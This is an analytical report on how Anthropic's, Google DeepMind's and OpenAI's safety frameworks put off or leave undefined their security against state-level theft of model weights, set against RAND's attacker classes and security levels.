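# Deferred Security Standards for State-Level Attackers in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

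## Model weights, classes of attacker and the frameworks that set security levels

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out the safeguards it will put in place as its models grow more capable. Three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each publish one that covers how well the company should guard the files that make up its models against theft. The frameworks describe fairly concrete protection against criminals and other attackers without state backing. But the companies have left protection against the most capable states undefined, made it depend on what the rest of the industry does, or turned it into a goal. A deferred security standard is a level of protection that a company puts off in one of these ways.

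### What a thief gains

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and most of what the developer has paid for ends up in them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

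Theft also weakens a model's safeguards. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs systems on its own servers that screen users' requests and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. A stolen copy keeps the trained refusals but not the server-side systems, and a thief who has the weights can erode the refusals with further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the same reasoning when it explains why security matters for the company's most capable models.

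A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights, because it cannot patch or switch off a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can share further copies. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Weights are also easier to guard than the rest of a developer's secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them can leave with it memorized. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who use them at work never need to read the whole file. A company can therefore store them in a few places and monitor the data that leaves.

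### RAND's attackers and levels

How secure model weights need to be depends on who might try to steal them. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based roughly on the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should withstand.

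| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
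| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND places insiders in OC3, although a disgruntled employee has far less than a million dollars to spend. The employee already has access, and RAND judged that stopping one takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions and applies them to research ideas instead of weights.

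"State-level attacker" can thus describe an attacker running either OC4 or OC5 operations, which differ greatly. OC4 operations are routine for a leading cyber power, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget, draws on expertise years ahead of anything public, and is among the handful that a state cares about most. A company's promise of protection "against states" is therefore vague unless it specifies which kind of operation it covers.

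SL4 differs from SL3 largely in what the defender trusts. At SL3, RAND recommends that the company reduce the number of people with access to the weights and require them all to use software that makes copying hard. It also recommends two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't give an attacker the weights.

SL4 assumes an attacker who knows many software flaws that the makers have not found. Software alone is therefore no longer considered a safe barrier, and the critical protections move into hardware. For example, a device can physically limit how fast data leaves the system. At one megabyte a second (an invented figure), copying out a terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. Another example is confidential computing, in which the processor shields the weights even while the model is running. The number of independent layers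 of protection rises to four.

At SL5, all weights except the copies that serve customers are kept on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules on moving data stop even authorised staff from taking much of it out of the room. The company has eight independent layers of security and uses formal mathematical methods to verify key hardware components. In 2024, RAND thought no one could achieve SL5.

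Meeting any of these levels does not guarantee that a theft will fail. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions. If a state mounted ten independent operations against one company in a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

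### A level's goal and its list of measures

Each RAND level has a goal, which defines the level, and a benchmark. At SL4, for example, the goal is that a system should withstand most OC4 operations. The benchmark is a list of example measures, such as the hardware limit on outgoing data, that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum for meeting the goal.

To compile the lists, RAND identified 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that defends itself only against criminals may never have considered them.

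RAND called its lists of security measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google quotes that sentence in a footnote to explain that it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its measures. This is reasonable, since RAND expected to revise the lists. But it means that "Security level 4" in a company's framework identifies the attacker to be stopped without specifying what the company will build. It is much harder for an auditor to check whether a system would defeat a foreign intelligence service than whether a device limits outgoing data.

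The experts agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely converged on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most disputed measures were those likely to reduce productivity and collaboration the most. This disagreement gives a company some reason not to adopt RAND's lists for the higher levels, though it could still write its own.

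### The if-then form of a framework

RAND's levels describe how strong a defence is, and a safety framework is meant to specify when a company needs that defence. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven included measures to secure model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

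The frameworks basically promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or will stop. For example, the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold required a tier of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. For the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights. If it met this and the other ASL-3 requirements, it could deploy the model.

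In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Under the rule, Anthropic began building the ASL-3 protections while its best model still did not need them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It then released Claude Opus 4 under the new standard in May 2025.

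Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 belong to different scales. ASL-3 also covers how a company deploys a model, and its security requirements have their own list of attackers. The list, which METR quotes, includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that develop a new attack specifically to target Anthropic.

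If a company makes an if-then promise without defining the safeguard, nobody can tell whether the safeguard is missing, and the company never has to face the consequence.

### Three ways to defer

The companies have been adding detail to the lower security tiers. In late 2025, Google recommended "Security level 2" for models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. By April 2026, it had replaced this with "Security level 2+" and a list of examples: dedicated teams for insider risk, background checks on staff with sensitive access, tests that imitate well-resourced attackers, and round-the-clock incident response. OpenAI requires security practices in six areas, including access management and auditing, for models at its "High" threshold. The companies have not added comparable detail to the tier meant for state attackers, although it would protect the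 most dangerous models against the strongest attackers.

The companies defer this protection in three forms, and what would count as breaking the promise is different in each.

A placeholder standard is a tier that a framework names without specifying the protections it requires. OpenAI's upper threshold, "Critical", is an example. In the version that METR reviewed, OpenAI requires extra safeguards for Critical models even during development, and expects to update the framework before it has such a model. Until OpenAI writes the standard, outsiders cannot judge whether the company falls short of it. OpenAI would clearly have failed if it developed a Critical model before making that update.

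In a conditional recommendation, a company names a security level but either commits to it only if other developers adopt it too or merely recommends it to the whole field. Google recommends Security level 4 for a model that can fully automate its AI researchers' work, and says that the whole field must adopt this level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry, but the company declines to commit to it alone. Readers can see roughly what protection each company has in mind, but a company can fall short of that level without breaking a commitment as long as its rivals have not adopted it.

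A company that sets a goal without committing to it does not wait for anyone else to act. It announces what it means to achieve, often with a date, and reports on its progress, but attaches no penalty to missing the goal. Anthropic keeps such goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". These goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for defeating the company's own misuse filters as well as the outside researchers it pays to find such weaknesses. The company gave itself until January 2027, said it had moderate confidence, and finished in October 2026.

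For security against states, the wording of the goal matters as much as the date. Anthropic plans to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it could complete them all and still have no defence that would stop such an attacker.

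## Anthropic's position: one company cannot promise protection against states

Anthropic has deferred a standard for state-level attackers in every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its reason has changed. In 2023, the company argued that nobody could yet specify the right protections. Since February 2026, it has argued that a single company may be unable to provide them, and that if it stopped work to try, the world could end up less safe.

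### The empty ASL-4 tier

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It noted that the comparison fails at the higher levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, so a laboratory knows what it has to contain, while the higher ASLs were meant for models that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3. It would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on for later levels.

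This promise is broader in one passage than in another. The sentence just quoted follows a remark about future levels "and their safety measures", which suggests that Anthropic would specify the protections as well. In the formal list of commitments, the company promised only to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". These evaluations test whether a model has reached a level, so on this reading Anthropic promised to work out how to recognise an ASL-4 model, but not what protections it would need.

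Anthropic's promise to pause until adequate protections were in place still gave the missing tier some force. Anthropic warned that the higher levels might require technical breakthroughs or "unusually stringent information security controls". A model's safety level depends on how much it adds to existing dangers, so the level could drop if the same dangerous information became widely available. But Anthropic would not lower a model's level because other companies' language models posed the same dangers. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

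The first ASL-3 standard also covered states. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the model weights, and states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense", which Anthropic did not quantify. Anthropic later excluded state programmes that target the company from the standard, reasoning that a model needing only ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase what such a programme could already do. This is sensible for ASL-3 models, but it left all protection against targeted state attacks to ASL-4, which had no content.

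In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4. If a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development, it would need at least ASL-3 security, and the company expected to need a higher standard that would "protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic planned to specify the requirements once its models reached an earlier checkpoint, doing a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks.

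The placeholder took its final form in version 2.1, in March 2025. Anthropic named two thresholds above those for ASL-3:

- CBRN-4 was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state's programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for example by designing new ones. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 security, and planned to add "more information about what those entail in a future update".
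- AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI development. It required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described only as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The company thought that even this might not be enough.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups and the commitment would add "unnecessary complexity". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It kept the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint but no longer planned to specify safeguards at that point. It now promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold once it could, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that had crossed that threshold.

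That last deadline was firmer than the 2023 promise in one respect, since it clearly covered the safeguards themselves. But it fell so late that Anthropic could have met it by publishing a standard the day before it began training the model that needed one, which is of little use if the protections take years to build.

Anthropic left the ASL-4 entries unchanged in version 2.2, released in May 2025. Its one change was to redefine which employees ASL-3 security had to stop. By then, the ASL-3 standard was far more detailed than the ASL-4 standard, which was only a clause naming the attacker. For ASL-3, Anthropic had criteria for access controls, monitoring, audits and the supply of hardware and software, and it expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work in security or related areas.

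Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. By then it had described two capabilities beyond ASL-3, withdrawn its promise to have evaluations ready for the next level, and written no protections beyond ASL-3. By Anthropic's own assessment, the deadline from version 2.1 never came due. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed even AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds, though it found that threshold "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

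### The case against committing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which a measure that would benefit everyone if all developers took it may achieve little, or do harm, if only one does. The earlier versions had committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company stops training until it can keep out a foreign intelligence service, its competitors can carry on with weaker defences and soon have equally dangerous models that a state can steal. The company that stopped falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections "set the pace", as Anthropic put it in version 3.0. If that is right, pausing alone would cost the company money and could also raise the total risk.

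Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This is in tension with the 2023 footnote, in which the company refused to let other developers' models lower its standards. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can believe both that its model is unacceptably dangerous and that withdrawing it would not reduce the risk to the world. Anthropic allows for this in version 3, where it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. For the theft of weights, the argument also depends on the empirical claim that one company's security does little good while its rivals' security remains weak.

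The company also doubts that it could meet a state-level standard. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 by itself and at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

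The illustration does not fully support Anthropic's position, because it concerns SL5, while the level Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models is roughly SL4, one step below. A company might be able to reach SL4 alone even if it could not reach SL5. Anthropic had also been more optimistic in versions 2.1 and 2.2, where it introduced the table that listed ASL-4 by saying that it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Version 2.2 was nine months old when the company announced that the safeguards might be impossible, and it did not explain in the announcement why its estimate had changed.

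Anthropic did explain why the help it had hoped for never came. In 2023, it expected that protection against states would be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped that by the time models became that capable, the danger would be obvious and governments would coordinate. But it proved hard to tell whether models had reached the capability thresholds. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial involving real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act. Meanwhile, government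 policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. This counts in its favour, because a weak ASL-4 would have let the company report full compliance while a state could still take the weights. Outsiders would have found that weakness harder to see than an open admission that no standard exists. Keeping the old rule was also risky, because a company that must halt as soon as it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and has no realistic way to meet the standard, has a strong motive to find that the model falls just short.

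In an appendix to its current policy, Anthropic also criticizes fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid" for future levels of capability, and it keeps the ASL labels only for protections it already has. For future levels, it prefers to specify what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover. The objection has some merit, because a list drawn up years ahead could require measures that no longer matter and miss attacks that AI has made easier.

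However, it explains little about ASL-4, which never had a list of controls. Even for ASL-3, Anthropic had moved in 2024 from prescribing specific controls to setting outcomes. The company could have given up lists and still committed to an outcome, such as stopping most routine operations by leading states. It refused because of the collective action problem and the doubts about feasibility.

### A recommendation beside a plan

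Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. As in version 3.0, Anthropic sets out a table in which each capability threshold has two entries, one for what the company plans to do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On security, the entries come to this:

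| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
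| AI systems placed where they could sabotage high-stakes work | Report on the systems, the monitoring and the risk | Internal restrictions and monitoring of AI systems; no level for theft |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | "Moonshot" research on extreme security; central records of AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

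SL4 appears only in the right-hand column. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises only ASL-3 security, a tier that does not cover targeted attacks by states, though this is a minimum and the company may do more. For automated research, it promises to study stronger security. According to a footnote, the column of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the table creates no further obligation.

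Anthropic has revised both of the thresholds that carry the SL4 recommendation. In version 3.0, a model crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause. The security entries beside the thresholds have stayed the same since February, so the revisions changed when state-level protection is needed without describing that protection more fully.

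Anthropic's recommendation doesn't quite fit its purpose. For automated research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that stolen weights will not make anyone, including groups backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that this would take security of roughly SL4. But a leading state might devote one of its few top-priority operations to stealing a model that could automate AI research, and SL4 is not designed to stop those operations.

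Anthropic also adjusts the security level to the attackers who remain outside a credible safety regime, because members of the regime would not have to guard their weights against one another. SL4 is therefore most needed when no such regime exists, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching it in that case. An agreement among AI companies alone would not remove the need for SL4, because it would not bind the states that might steal the weights.

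The company has replaced its duty to pause with a duty to disclose. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, such as the one from August 2026, and discuss in it whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether it meets the corresponding recommendations. It may sometimes defend a decision to proceed by arguing that the marginal risk is low because its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it relies on this argument when the overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

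Anthropic must get outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. This could matter a good deal for security, where companies have good reason to withhold details. The reviewers see nearly everything, but Anthropic's criteria for choosing them call for experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and do not mention security. Anthropic may give different sections to different specialists, so it could still appoint a security specialist.

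### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy lists three scenarios in which Anthropic makes firmer commitments. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

In one scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, "along the lines of" its recommendations for the industry, that catastrophic risk is contained. For security, this would mean something like SL4. The obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so the commitment secures the weights only if the company can build the defences before its rivals catch up. If it were nine months ahead and needed two years to reach SL4 (both figures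 are invented), it would wait at most nine months and could then proceed without that protection.

Anthropic comes under a different duty if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture", and delay its own work until it does. If all of them had reached SL4, Anthropic would be under real pressure to follow. But the comparison is between overall postures, so it could argue that better safeguards against misuse made up for weaker protection of the weights. The duty does not arise if even one of these competitors cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Evidence about competitors will also be scarce, because companies hide the details of their defences from attackers, which is partly why Anthropic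 redacts its public safety goals.

The remaining scenario needs only one competitor and applies however capable anyone's models are. If a rival has introduced a measure that reduces risk significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to match it. For instance, if another developer showed that it could cheaply limit the data leaving its servers with hardware, Anthropic would have to try to do the same, but would not necessarily delay any model in the meantime.

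None of these scenarios covers an ordinary race, in which several developers have highly capable models or soon will, and at least one is poorly protected. In such a race, Anthropic might have to copy a cheap improvement, but it would not have to wait for SL4. This is the situation described in the collective action argument, and Anthropic considers it likely. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix leaves out, but does not promise to do so. It describes the commitments as high-level and limited, and expects to often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

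The company's longer-term answer is regulation, which would also bind its competitors. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results.

### The security goals in the Roadmap

In the meantime, Anthropic sets out what it will do by itself in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. These are meant to act as a "forcing function" that makes the company do difficult work it would otherwise put off. Security improvements need people from many departments, with different managers and priorities, and the work can conflict with commercial aims. A widely known goal with a date gives them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic wants the goals to be ambitious but achievable. People won't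 organise their work around a target that nobody expects to reach, which is an argument against simply writing SL4 into the plan.

The company cites its experience with ASL-3 as evidence. It credits the old policy with driving the development of its classifiers, the systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and says the ASL-3 standard as a whole proved feasible. But the old policy made those safeguards a condition for training and launching new models, so staff who missed the target would have delayed a release. Missing a Roadmap goal has no such consequence, so the success of ASL-3 is better evidence for binding requirements than for public goals.

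The record since February 2026 gives a more direct test, although Anthropic grades itself. These are the goals that bear on the security of its models:

| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects begun by 2 April |
| For a simulated high-security research environment, list the components and estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
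| Build a prototype to verify which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; two areas added |

The simulated environment is the most relevant to stopping states. Anthropic wanted to test, at very small scale, how its researchers would work on isolated networks with limited remote connections and matching physical security, and how much productivity they would lose. In early May, it delayed the first phase by four and a half months so that the same people could work on general hardening, which it expected to improve safety more. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought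 powerful AI might arrive.

By October, the company was more positive. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and revised goals, the company had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell, and studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to working without an outside connection. It had listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into production. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical security in the original design, and it published no figures for cost or time, which would have been the most useful result for judging whether a company can reach SL4 alone.

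The other moonshot project produced a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. This would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model, but it does not stop someone from copying the weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal traffic of model outputs, which has already caught one rare and harmless fault.

Anthropic moved both projects to the archive in October. It classed only one of the remaining goals under security, the general levelling up. The company describes this as getting many small things right, because security is only as strong as its weakest link, and has added physical security at data centres as it builds more of its own. This may well be the best use of its effort, since an attacker with a state's resources will also use an easy way in if there is one. But the goal's summary does not specify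 what class of attacker the resulting security should withstand, and the Roadmap no longer has a dated goal for the extreme security that the policy pairs with automated research.

Anthropic also thought it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. But the levelling up is not due until July 2027, which could be months after its systems reach that capability.

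## Google DeepMind's position: the highest security is worth its cost only if the whole field adopts it

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, also makes protection against states depend on what other developers do. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but leaves it out of its own plan. Google recommends a security level for each of its main capability thresholds, with SL4 for the highest, and applies these recommendations to every frontier developer, including itself. However, it allows itself to proceed with weaker security if other developers' security for similar models is no stronger.

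### From Google's own scale to RAND's

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* introduced Google's first security scale in May 2024, before RAND published its final report. The scale ran from level 0 to level 4. At level 0, a developer uses ordinary business controls such as multi-factor authentication. At level 4, people generally cannot access the weights, even with a colleague's agreement, and the most valuable models run on dedicated hardware that uses confidential computing. Google equated level 4 with roughly "RAND L5" on the scale in an earlier RAND working paper. RAND's final report set stricter requirements for SL5, including a network with no outside connection, so Google's level 4 looks closer to what RAND now calls SL4.

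Google planned to decide later which security level each capability threshold needed. In the meantime, if a model triggered the company's early warning tests before suitable protections were ready, Google said it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to make sure that no model crossed a threshold without those protections.

A critic objected in the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that some employees would keep individual access to the weights at every level below the top. The critic had also assumed that Google was already around level 2 or 3, and was disappointed to see the "status quo" at level 0. But Google described level 0 as industry-standard controls, so "status quo" may not refer to Google's own defences.

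Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) replaced Google's own security scale with RAND's and gave each threshold a level. It adopted RAND's goals without its example measures, as has every version since. Readers could now see which attackers Google had in mind for each threshold, but the framework no longer described the strongest protections. Google restored a little detail in September 2025, when it wrote in a footnote that SL4 "may include" isolating the weights, improving data centre security, hardening infrastructure and leaving attackers fewer points to target. It has not restored the mentions of dedicated hardware or confidential computing.

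| Capability threshold | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | SL2 | Security Level 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
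| Full automation of AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

Version 2.0 also had an SL2 threshold for models that could cheaply automate attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google removed this threshold in version 3.0.

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists nothing newer, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September 2026 that version 3.1 was still the latest.

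### Why misuse gets Security Level 2+

Security Level 2+ is Google's addition to the RAND scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing, such as the staff checks and round-the-clock incident response described earlier, reviewing training data for signs of tampering, and processing untrusted inputs in isolated environments.

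Security Level 2+ covers much the same attackers as SL3 despite its lower number, since insiders and criminal syndicates belong to OC3. Google does not explain why it stopped short of SL3. The reason may be how much SL3's measures interfere with research, since at that level Google also mentions preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone and stopping data from leaving.

A GovAI staff member welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, particularly because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. The post describes Google as committing to a higher standard, but Google uses the word "recommend".

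For weapons, the threshold covers models that give people or groups with low to medium resources enough extra help to cause severe harm. Google accepts that the theft or leak of such a model could be "highly damaging", because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. It asks for no more than Security Level 2+ because the groups that would gain the most from the model are unlikely to be able to carry out an OC3 theft.

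This reasoning assumes that whoever steals the model will also use it. But a criminal syndicate could sell the stolen weights, or an intelligence service could lose control of its stolen copy. Google used the same reasoning to justify SL2 in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), and barely changed the reasoning when it later raised the level. The reasoning explains why Google does not go higher, but not why it added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

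Anthropic once planned to require ASL-4 for models that could help a state's weapons programme. Google has no separate threshold for such models, so its reasoning on weapons never covers theft by an attacker with a state's resources.

For cyberattacks, Google does acknowledge that "well-resourced state actors" might want to steal a model that greatly assists such attacks, but it still recommends the same Security Level 2+, which would not stop a determined state. It expects that defenders could respond to a theft by automating their own work and that society could adapt, so it concludes that stronger security would probably not justify "the resulting costs to innovation".

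Whether that is reasonable depends largely on timing. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, while the organisations under attack need time to find and fix their weaknesses. If defenders already have equally good models and use them widely, the damage may be limited. Google doesn't estimate how long defenders would need to adjust. It was more open about its uncertainty in version 2.0 of its framework, where it called the net costs of a theft "relatively ambiguous".

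Google makes a similar case about manipulation. It thinks a model able to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale would do harm more slowly, and that society could defend itself. Google calls this threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

### Why AI research gets SL3 and SL4

Google recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research because a thief could use one to build more capable models, which might cross the other thresholds. This could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI.

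SL3 applies to a model that has already contributed to a substantial acceleration of AI progress. In version 3.0, Google added a reason for not setting a higher security level. It expects the acceleration to come from systems of several models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. This is plausible, but a well-funded thief could build similar systems around the stolen model, and this protection would weaken if the methods became widely known.

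SL3 also fits poorly with Google's reasoning on weapons, where the company set the security level by considering who would benefit from a stolen model and how capable they would be of stealing it. Only an organisation with a great deal of computing power could make full use of a model that accelerates AI research. States are among the most likely to have that much computing power, and SL3 does not cover their targeted operations. Google's reasoning for low security on weapons would therefore support a level above SL3 for models that accelerate AI research.

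Google has also narrowed the threshold. In version 2.0, it covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that "has been used" to do so, and Google has dropped the figure. A newly trained model that could double the pace of research therefore does not meet the current definition until someone has used it for that, though Google's early warning tests may prompt it to act sooner. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats.

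SL4 applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to reach much more powerful capabilities "in a short amount of time". Google thinks this could be catastrophic if there is no effective defence against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman AI systems. In October 2026, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

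Google does not recommend SL5 for any threshold and does not explain why. The most likely reason is feasibility, given RAND's doubts about SL5. As with Anthropic's recommendation, SL4 would leave a model that automates research exposed to a state's top-priority operations. However, Google calls its levels the "minimum appropriate" and says that its actual security may commonly exceed them.

### The cost to innovation

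Google mentions the cost to innovation in its reasons for every level except the one for weapons. For cyberattacks, manipulation and accelerated research, it treats that cost as a reason against stronger security. Full automation is the only case where Google concludes that developers should accept "substantial innovation costs".

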